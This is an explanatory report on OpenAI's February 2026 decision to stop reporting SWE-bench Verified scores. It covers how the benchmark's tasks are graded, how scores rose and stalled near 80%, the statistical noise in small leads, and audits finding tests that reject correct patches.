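# OpenAI's decision to stop using SWE-bench Verified: flawed tests, memorized answers and what replaced it

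## What is SWE-bench Verified, and what did OpenAI announce?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of grading, that measures how well AI models repair real software. Its 500 tasks come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published it in August 2024 with the researchers who made SWE-bench, an older and larger benchmark. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of new model launches. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting them.

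OpenAI's announcement, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), is based on two findings. Many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, which rejected working code. Every leading model that OpenAI examined had also seen at least some of the tasks and their solutions during training, a problem that researchers call contamination. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and no longer reflected real gains in skill. It recommended that other developers also stop reporting the scores and use SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind from the data company Scale AI, until new benchmarks were ready.

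On July 8, 2026, four and a half months later, OpenAI withdrew that last piece of advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

In Latent Space's interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, released on the day of the February announcement, the OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins called SWE-bench Verified "effectively saturated and also highly contaminated". Saturated means that scores are so close to the highest fair score that differences between models mean little. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI who had worked on Verified in 2024, said in the same interview that it was still useful for measuring whether a model can fix a small, well-described problem. But OpenAI no longer trusted further improvement beyond about 80%.

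Not every developer has stopped reporting Verified scores. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from developers' own model documents lists scores of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, both from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The research group Epoch AI still has a page for the benchmark, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, but has labelled it "Flawed". In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) treats OpenAI's reversal as the most visible case of a problem that researchers had pointed out for years, and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail".

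### How a task works

Every task starts from a fix that a human programmer has already made. Someone who uses an open-source project reports a fault by opening an *issue* on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code. A developer then submits a fix as a *pull request*, a proposed change that the people who run the project can accept or refuse. A careful pull request includes both the fix and new tests, which are short pieces of code that run the program and check the result.

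In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), most of them at Princeton University, turned this history into coding tasks for AI models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the developer's tests are hidden from the model and used to grade it. The rest of the pull request is the *gold patch*, the human-written code change that serves as the reference solution.

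A model's attempt at a task then runs as follows:

1. The grading software restores the project's code to its state just before the human fix.
2. The model receives that code and the text of the issue. It sees neither the gold patch nor the hidden tests, and the benchmark's authors cut any comments that people added to the issue after the developer had begun work, since these might give the answer away.
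3. The model edits the code. Its edits make up a *patch*, a file that lists which lines to add and which to remove.
4. The grading software takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests.

The hidden tests fall into two groups. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the model has solved the issue. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the model has broken something that used to work. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks an older feature earns nothing. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, and on Verified each task counts for 0.2 percentage points.

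The grader never compares the model's patch with the gold patch, so a model can solve the problem in a way the original developer never considered, as long as its patch passes the tests. This makes grading automatic and takes little effort, but the score is reliable only if the tests are, and developers wrote them to check only their own fixes. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function that exists only in the gold patch, because nobody can guess an arbitrary name, but OpenAI's audit later found that some remained.

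A model has to search a large codebase to make a small repair. Across the original 2,294 tasks, the average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines, while the average gold patch adds or removes about 33 lines. The typical task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

### One task from issue to grade

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the post that presented the benchmark, gives an example of a task that works as it should. The task comes from sympy, a Python library that does algebra with symbols. A user found that sympy's `kernS` function, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`.

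The issue is only a few lines long. Under the title "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment", the user gives the input that causes the crash, the error message, and the line of code responsible, `hit = kern in s`. That line reads the variable `kern` before the function has given it a value.

The model gets those few lines and the whole of sympy as it stood at the time. It has to find `kernS`, work out why `kern` has no value for this input, and change the code. It could fix the bug in more than one way, such as moving the faulty line to a place where `kern` always has a value or setting `kern` to something sensible beforehand.

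The FAIL_TO_PASS test adds a check to sympy's existing ones that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The old code crashes on this call and fails the test. With any correct repair, the call returns the expression and the test passes. The grader also runs the PASS_TO_PASS tests, so the task would count as unsolved if the model stopped the crash but caused sympy to misread another expression that an older test covers.

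The task is fair because the test requires only what the user asked for. The developers who reviewed it for OpenAI gave it the top rating on both main questions, whether the issue is clear and whether the tests accept every valid solution.

### Models and scaffolds

A language model only produces text. To open files, run commands and edit code, it needs other software around it, called a *scaffold*, and the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. Jimenez and colleagues used very little scaffolding in 2023. A keyword search picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write its patch from those in one go. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or 4.8% when they gave it exactly the files that the gold patch changes.

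In August 2024, OpenAI cited results for GPT-4 that ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the benchmark. A score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and two companies that report Verified results may not have measured quite the same thing. To compare models alone, the SWE-bench team runs them all in the same bare setup, a simple loop with access to a command line and no other tools. The team warns that results from the first and second versions of this setup are not necessarily comparable. Epoch AI runs its own tests on the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could validate on its own computers, and it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

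### What Verified changed

OpenAI began using the original SWE-bench to track how well its models could work without supervision, as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for monitoring dangerous capabilities. It soon found that some failures came from flaws in the benchmark or its setup. Some tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue, and some issues were too vague to tell what the fix should do. Some tests also failed whatever the model wrote, because the software environment was hard to set up correctly.

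OpenAI's example of an over-specific test came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that one function accepts a setting named `copy` but ignores it, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The project's developers decided to retire the setting, although the obvious fix was to make it work. The hidden test checks that the function warns users of the change in the exact words the developers agreed on, in a discussion that the model isn't given. A model could hardly pass except by luck or by having already read the answer.

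All of these faults lower scores. In 2024, OpenAI worried that the benchmark made models look less capable than they were, which is the wrong way for a safety measurement to err. To build Verified, it had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. It discarded every task in which at least one reviewer reported a serious fault, then selected 500 of the rest.

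The review addressed the fairness of the tasks but could not address contamination, because the tasks still came from the public code of well-known projects. OpenAI noted at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen them.

### What the 59.4% figure refers to

In its February 2026 announcement, OpenAI reported serious faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. It audited only 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3, one of its own models, did not solve them reliably in 64 attempts. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so the audit does not show that most of the benchmark is broken.

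The 82 tasks, 16.4% of the full set, are best read as a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 in this round. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests are unlikely to be impossible to pass, but examining only failures would not reveal tests that are too lenient. Latent Space's summary described more than 60% of the remaining problems as "unsolvable", a stronger claim than OpenAI's "extremely difficult or impossible".

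### Timeline

The entries for March and June 2024 and for July 2025 come from the list of news that SWE-bench keeps on its website.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Jimenez and colleagues publish SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks. |
| March 2024 | SWE-bench Lite appears, a selection of 300 tasks that costs less to run. |
| June 2024 | The benchmark's authors move grading into Docker, software that gives every task the same environment on any computer. |
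| August 13, 2024 | OpenAI and the authors of SWE-bench release SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks. |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of 100 lines of Python, reaches 65% on Verified. |
| February 23, 2026 | OpenAI stops reporting Verified scores, asks other developers to do the same and recommends SWE-bench Pro. |
| June 2026 | R&D World lists a Verified score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. |
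| July 8, 2026 | OpenAI withdraws its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. |
| November 15, 2026 | Ganhotra calls for published audits of every coding leaderboard. |

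## How did scores rise from 33% to 80%, and why did the rise slow?

In August 2024, the best score OpenAI got from its model GPT-4o on the new benchmark was 33.2%, or 166 of the 500 tasks. Fifteen months later, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 404 tasks. The table lists the main steps in between and the scores that followed, up to the month OpenAI stopped reporting them.

The figures up to November 2025 come from the developers' own posts and documents, except those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which R&D World reported. The last three rows give developers' figures collected by the SWE-bench Verified pages of There's An AI For That and Steel.

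| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 33.2% | Agentless scaffold, single run |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (Anthropic) | 49.0% | Simple scaffold with two tools |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 62.3% | 70.3% with a custom scaffold |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 69.1% | 477 tasks |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 72.5% and 72.7% | 79.4% and 80.2% with several attempts per task |
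| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 74.9% | 477 tasks, extra prompt |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 77.2% | 500 tasks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 80.9% | No extended thinking, average of five runs |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 80.0% | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 80.8% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 80.6% | With step-by-step reasoning |

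The early gains were large. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15.6 percentage points higher than its predecessor, or 78 tasks at five tasks per point. Cheaper models followed close behind the best ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 71.0% for the small model GPT-5 mini, higher than o3's score in April.

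### Why companies wanted the number

Many older coding benchmarks used short exercises like those in programming contests and job interviews. Anthropic explained in 2024 that SWE-bench had become popular partly because its tasks were real engineering work, and partly because no model had yet passed 50% on Verified, which left plenty of room to improve. The score also depended on the scaffold, the software built around the model, so a start-up could compete by building a better scaffold for someone else's model. Olivia Watkins of OpenAI told Latent Space that Verified had been one of the field's "North Star" benchmarks for coding.

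The score was also easy to advertise. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* presents the 74.9% simply as a result in "real-world coding". A TechRadar headline called GPT-5-Codex's 74.5% a "success rate on real world coding", and InfoQ named the benchmark in its headline *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Tops SWE-Bench Verified* (2025). Anthropic's sales page *The best AI for developers* opens with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3%, the score with the custom scaffold, which is eight points above the model's score in the standard setup.

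### Why the scores are not strictly comparable

Developers choose how to test their own models, and the scaffold is often the choice that matters most. Brand and Denain (2025) give several examples in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless, which produced OpenAI's figure. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with Agentless, but Epoch AI, using its own tools, got only 33%. Some models often used those tools incorrectly, which made the whole attempt fail.

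Testers who run every model in the same setup tend to get lower scores than the developers do. On Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic reported 49.0% for the same version. The independent tester Vals AI got 69.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.4% for GPT-5.2, according to *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page by Verdent, which sells a coding tool. GPT-5.2's 5.6-point lead in that setup is twice its lead in the developers' own figures.

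A developer can also raise a score by letting a model try each task several times. For the higher scores in *Introducing Claude 4*, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, threw out any patch that broke the project's visible tests, and had another model choose the best of the rest without using the hidden tests. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2% in May 2025, six months before Opus 4.5 passed 80% without this method. Opus 4.5's 80.9% is the mean of five separate runs, which makes the figure steadier but doesn't raise it on average.

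Prompts and thinking budgets vary too. A thinking budget limits the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may write while it reasons about a problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 80.6% with a budget of 64,000 tokens and 80.9% with no extended thinking, and Anthropic used the higher figure as its headline score. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, after finding that the same prompt did not help o3. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, lists 81.42% for Claude Opus 4.6 with a changed prompt, compared with 80.8% in the table.

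OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks that did not run reliably on its computers, and published a list of them. GPT-5's 74.9% is therefore about 357 solved tasks out of 477. Its score on the full set would have been between 71.5%, if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks, and 76.1%, if it had solved them all. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released the same week and tested on all 500 tasks, scored 74.5%, which is within that range, so the published figures don't show which model was better.

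Leaving tasks out probably has a smaller effect than those limits suggest. Epoch AI explains on its SWE-bench Verified page that it drops 16 tasks, for reasons such as tests that need internet access. It calculated that dropping them would change GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark authors' leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. But the choice of denominator can still change a score by more than many advertised leads. Some sources list Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.3%, and others, including Keenable, list it at 63.7%. Both figures fit about 311 solved tasks, divided either by all 500 or by the 489 that Epoch AI says Anthropic used for that model.

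### How large a lead has to be

Scores would be somewhat uncertain even under identical test conditions, because the 500 tasks are only a sample of the bugs a model might be asked to fix. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one that a very large set of similar tasks would give. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 80% on 500 tasks, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points (nine tasks). The conventional 95% range for the true rate is then roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

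If two models with scores near 80% were each tested on a separate sample of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points. A lead would have to reach five points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The error is smaller here because both models face the same tasks and mostly solve the same ones. If they disagree on 40 tasks, for example, the standard error is √40/500, or about 1.3 points, and a convincing lead is still about 2.5 points. The real error is probably somewhat larger, because nearly half the tasks come from a single project and so are not fully independent.

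By this standard, a lead of 0.5 points, or two to three tasks, is well within the noise. A lead of 0.1 points is half a task, so it can only come from averaging several runs or leaving out some of the 500 tasks.

Companies and journalists still emphasized small leads. Anthropic called Claude Opus 4 the world's best coding model, partly because it scored 72.5%. Beebom's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* compared that score with 72.1% for OpenAI's codex-1, a difference of two tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes American and Chinese developers "competing for small leads", and the host of Latent Space joked that the companies took turns raising the record by 0.1.

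By late February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 all scored between 79.6% and 80.9%. That 1.3-point range is smaller than the standard error of any single score, so the order of the six models means very little. The six-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 is less likely to be due to chance, because it would be more than twice the standard error of the difference even if the two models had been tested on separate samples.

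### What the tasks contain

Most of the 500 tasks are small. The developers who reviewed them for OpenAI in 2024 estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. The task counts below are from Vals AI, and the average number of lines that the gold patch changes is from Brand and Denain.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 39% | 5 |
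| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 1% | – |

Most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks (91%) should take under an hour. The evaluation organisation METR found that the gold patches in its sample of Verified tasks changed about 17 lines on average, compared with about 33 in the original SWE-bench (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026).

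The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain describe an earlier check in which METR had engineers fix six of the tasks. The four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the whole benchmark, though, and it isn't clear how well those engineers knew the projects.

About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are requests for new features, and the rest reorganise existing code. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, and over 80% come from the five largest of the 12 projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain add that models were probably trained on code from these projects, which may make the tasks easier than similar ones in a company's private code.

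This mix largely results from how the benchmark was built. Requiring an accepted fix that came with new tests favours small, isolated bugs, and the 2024 review removed unclear issues. OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could, but the share of tasks estimated to take under an hour rose from 78% in the original SWE-bench to 91% in Verified. Brand and Denain concluded that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help. It would be much weaker evidence that a model can design new software or work from vague requirements, which take up a good part of an engineer's time.

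### The slowdown

From August 2024 to August 2025, the best score rose by almost 42 points. In the next six months, as OpenAI noted in its February 2026 announcement, it rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. All of that gain came in the first three and a half months, between the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Over the following three months, new models from several companies scored about 80%.

Some slowing was inevitable, because a model that solves 75% of the tasks has only 25 points left to gain. The percentage drop in failed tasks is a fairer measure of progress. The share of failed tasks fell by 24% between GPT-4o and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 66.8% to 51.0%) and also by 24% between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (from 25.1% to 19.1%), although the second drop took about 15 weeks instead of 10. By this measure, progress was still fairly healthy until November 2025, so only the standstill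 afterwards needs explaining.

Long tasks alone can't explain the slowdown. Reviewers estimated that only 45 tasks would take an engineer more than an hour, so a model that failed all of them could still score 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 95 tasks in an average run, so at least 50 of its failures were on tasks that reviewers thought an engineer could finish within an hour.

Users also noticed a real difference between GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 that barely showed in benchmark scores, according to the host of Latent Space. That is only an impression, but it fits with a problem in the benchmark. However, the SWE-bench Verified page on There's An AI For That lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% in April 2026, so 80% was not a hard limit.

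In response to the slowdown, OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tasks.

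## What did OpenAI's audit find wrong with the tests?

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault that even one of them reported.

Running a model many times separates the tasks it cannot pass from those it happened to fail. A model with a 5% chance of passing a task on each attempt would pass at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. But OpenAI did not limit the audit to tasks that o3 never passed, and it did not say how often o3 had to pass a task to count as solving it "consistently". The threshold was probably below 100%, because passing the 362 tasks outside the audit every time would have given o3 a score of at least 72.4%, above its published 69.1%. Alternatively, OpenAI may have used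 a better setup for the audit than for the published score.

Olivia Watkins told Latent Space she believed the reviewers could look at the models' own attempts. She said this makes faults much easier to find than looking for them "in the abstract". The attempts can include a working patch that the tests reject, which a reviewer with only the issue, the tests and the gold patch would have to imagine.

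### The results

OpenAI sorted most of the 82 faulty tasks into two types. A *narrow test* requires an implementation detail that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix written another way fails. A *wide test* checks for behavior that the description doesn't mention.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
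| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| No serious fault reported | 56 | 40.6% | 11.2% |

OpenAI says only that the seven "other" tasks did not fit either type. o3 seems to have failed the 56 tasks in the last row through its own errors, which left room for a better model to make more than 11 percentage points of real progress.

In the summary of its post, OpenAI says all 82 tasks have tests that "reject functionally correct submissions". Its detailed account describes the problems more broadly, as being in "test design and/or problem description". The difference is small for narrow and wide tests, because their fault is a mismatch between the test and the description, which a benchmark's maintainers could fix by changing either. For the seven unclassified tasks, OpenAI gives no evidence that the tests reject correct code, so the summary's claim is secure for 75 tasks, or 54.3% of those audited.

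### A function name that the issue never mentions

OpenAI's example of a narrow test is `pylint-4551`. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, and it comes with a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user reported that pyreverse ignores *type hints*, the notes that programmers add to their code to show what kind of value a variable should hold. The user gave this line as an example:

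`def __init__(self, a: str = None):`

The hint `str` means that `a` should hold text, but pyreverse can't infer this from the default value `None`. The user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

A model could solve this by reading the hint at any suitable point before pyreverse draws the diagram. The developer who fixed the issue put that step into a new function, `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load the function by name:

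`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

Python runs this line before any test in the file. If it cannot find a function with that exact name in that place, it stops with an import error and runs none of the tests. They all count as failures, including any that would only have checked the finished diagram. A patch that draws the diagram correctly but names its function `read_type_hint` therefore gets the same grade as no patch.

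A correct solution doesn't need a function called `get_annotation`, and many valid solutions fail with the import error. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating a function with that name, which is a reasonable guess because "annotation" is Python's term for a type hint. Glaese complained that, with scores near 80%, further gains had begun to measure an agent's ability to guess such names.

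### Three issues behind one description

The example of a wide test, `sympy-18199`, concerns the function `nthroot_mod` in the algebra library sympy. Given three numbers *a*, *n* and *p*, the function is meant to find whole numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it missed the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The user's example was `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, where 0 is a valid answer because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

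A programmer could fix this with one extra check that returns 0 whenever *p* divides *a*. But the developer's pull request closed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, and according to its release note, the function now supports *composite moduli* (values of *p* that are not prime).

Composite moduli make the problem much harder. For example, four values of *x* below 15 (1, 4, 11 and 14) give an *x*² that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. The usual way to find them is to solve the problem separately for 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15, and then combine the answers. The user who reported the missing zero did not ask for support for composite moduli.

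The task description comes only from that user's issue, but the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. They got no credit for the fix because a model has to pass every test.

A model might guess a missing function name, but it is unlikely to solve two additional problems that the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI nevertheless labels both kinds of task "extremely difficult or impossible" and does not say how many of the 82 are impossible.

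### Why 59.4% does not apply to the other tasks

Unfair tests cause failures, so they are more common among the tasks o3 failed than in the benchmark as a whole. The overall rate could still be higher than 16.4%, because a model can pass an unfair test if the unstated detail is the one most programmers would choose, or if the model saw the solution in training. OpenAI would not have reviewed tasks that o3 solved consistently for either reason.

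The audit's main weakness is that it also lacked a comparison group. OpenAI does not report having its engineers review any tasks that o3 solved every time, so there is no way to tell how often they would have objected to a fair task. If each of the six reviewers independently objected to 10% of fair tasks, at least one of them would object to 47% of those tasks. The second team was there to catch such errors, but OpenAI does not say how many objections it rejected. Reviewers who knew that a strong model had failed a task may also have been quicker to blame the test.

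### Independent checks of all 500 tasks

Two research groups have since examined the whole benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges. Each judge saw the issue and the tests, but not the gold patch or the rest of the code, and assessed whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. The judges scored each task from 1 (fine) to 4 (significantly overspecified), and the researchers flagged a task only if both judges gave it at least 3.

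They first tried this method on 206 tasks for which they already had good evidence about fairness. It flagged 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found unfair. It also flagged 4% of the tasks that reviewers had cleared and that nearly all leading systems could solve. These results give an error rate, which OpenAI's audit lacks. But both groups consist of clear cases, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

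The judges flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. In 78 of them, the tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as the exact wording of a message. In the other 39, the tests depend on how the developer wrote the fix, as in `pylint-4551`. Among projects with more than two tasks, pylint had the highest rate, with five of its 10 tasks flagged. Sympy had 23 of 75 flagged.

The results support OpenAI's decision to look for flaws among the tasks that models failed. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best systems on the public leaderboard had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of these systems had solved, which is barely above the method's false alarm rate. If OpenAI's figure of 59.4% applied to the tasks that models solve easily, the judges should have flagged far more of them.

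Unfair tests are also more common in longer tasks. The judges flagged 13% of the tasks that reviewers in 2024 had expected to take under 15 minutes, and 58% of those expected to take over an hour. A longer fix involves more choices that a test might depend on. But most of the benchmark's tasks are short, and 91 of the 117 flagged tasks were expected to take an hour or less. Unfair tests can therefore explain many of the puzzling failures on short tasks during the slowdown of late 2025.

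### Regrading the failed patches

The success rate on flagged tasks may be low because the tasks are hard, rather than because the tests reject correct patches. To check, Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and regraded old patches. They had Claude Opus 5.5 remove only the requirements that the issue did not specify. They accepted a new test only if the unrepaired code still failed it, the gold patch passed it, and the patches that had solved the original task also passed it.

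They then took 2,186 patches from the 30 leading systems. Each had failed a flagged task's FAIL_TO_PASS tests without breaking anything that used to work. With the looser tests, 1,331 of them (61%) passed.

One of these tasks, `django-11790`, is to make a web form include the HTML attribute `maxlength` again. The original test passes only if the program stores the limit as the number 255. Most of the failed patches stored it as the text "255", as Django does elsewhere, and produced the same web page. When the test checked the page instead, 22 of 23 failed patches passed.

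In `pylint-4661`, the original test contradicts the request. The user asked pylint to store its data according to a standard that specifies the folder `~/.local/share/`, but the test requires the folder for temporary cache files. None of the 30 systems passed. All 30 of their patches passed the looser test, but that test would also accept an unsuitable folder such as `/tmp/pylint`.

Looser tests let more patches through even when the original tests were fair. To measure this effect, the researchers forced the model to loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the looser ones, and most of those came from five tasks. The researchers read some of the patches for those five, and most had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The same thing has probably happened on some flagged tasks, so 61% is an upper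 limit on the share of correct patches. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the experiment is not a fully independent check of their verdicts. But the gap between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless the original tests had rejected many correct patches.

### Pull requests that do not match their issues

The other group, Wang, Xu and He (2026) from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, compared each pull request with its issue by hand. *PAIChecker* reports a mismatch in 68 of the 500 tasks, or 13.6%. In 12 of these, the pull request resolved several issues but the task described only one, as in `sympy-18199`. In another of the 12, `sphinx-10614`, from a tool that builds documentation, the developer closed three issues at once.

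Wang and colleagues' total includes problems other than unfair tests. In 30 tasks, the developer's fix was incomplete or introduced new bugs, and in a few others, an earlier fix had already done part of the work, which could make the task easier. They found only one task whose test requires exact wording missing from the issue, whereas Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 78 whose tests accept only one of several valid choices. The difference is probably because Wang and colleagues were looking for disagreements between a pull request and an issue, and a pull request can match its issue perfectly and still come with an overly specific test.

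Wang and colleagues found a mismatch in 14 (41.2%) of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard systems had solved, compared with 5.7% of tasks that more than 100 systems had solved. They describe this as consistent with OpenAI's analysis but point out that a correlation does not show that the mismatches caused the failures.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the day after the announcement, attacks OpenAI's choice of replacement but agrees with OpenAI that Verified can reject correct solutions.

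### How high could a fair score be?

If a model could not fairly solve any of the 82 tasks OpenAI found flawed, it could solve at most 418 of the 500, a *ceiling* of 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was about 404 tasks. That would leave room for only about 14 more, which would largely explain why scores had stopped rising.

Other estimates of the number of faulty tasks give different ceilings. The table counts every task in each estimate as impossible to solve fairly, which is too strict for most of them.

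| Estimate | Faulty tasks | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 25–50 | 90–95% |
| SWE-bench's authors, according to Latent Space | 25–65 | 87–95% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 82 | 83.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, all mismatches | 68 | 86.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, all flagged tasks | 117 | 76.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, highest severity only | 39 | 92.2% |

Much of the disagreement is about how unfair a test has to be before it counts as flawed. Aggarwal and Hu's figures differ by almost 16 percentage points depending on whether the 78 milder cases are included, and OpenAI's estimate falls in between. Aggarwal and Hu's lower ceiling on scores is clearly too low as a practical limit, since the 30 leading systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average.

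Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10% has the weakest support. Brand and Denain, who made it, argued that the projects' maintainers had accepted every fix and that three people had reviewed every task. But a maintainer who accepts a fix has no reason to check whether its tests would accept a different one. The argument therefore depends on the 2024 human review, in which reviewers approved the tasks that OpenAI later found faulty. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page still gives the range, but as an earlier estimate.

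In April 2026, Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, responded to OpenAI's post in a comment on Hacker News. He wrote that Verified was "now saturated at 93.9%", a score Anthropic had reached, and that anyone below it still had room to improve. Other users replied that this did not address OpenAI's complaint about rejected solutions. Watkins had been more cautious in February, when Latent Space asked her what the ceiling was. She said it was "really hard to say", but thought models might already have reached the highest score possible without contamination.

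Scores have since risen far above 83.6%, the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. Vals AI has archived the benchmark because scores were saturated. On its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, last updated on September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 has 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 has 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol has 96.2%. Of the 88 entries, 17 are above the ceiling. Anthropic reported an average of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 over five runs of its own, and still described the tasks as verified by engineers to be solvable.

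Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in Vals AI's test, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI found flawed. Most of the 82 must therefore be possible to pass in some way. An unrepresentative sample cannot explain the conflict between the model's score and the audit, because the 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark however OpenAI chose them. One Hacker News user had noticed the same conflict in April and wondered whether the sample was the cause.

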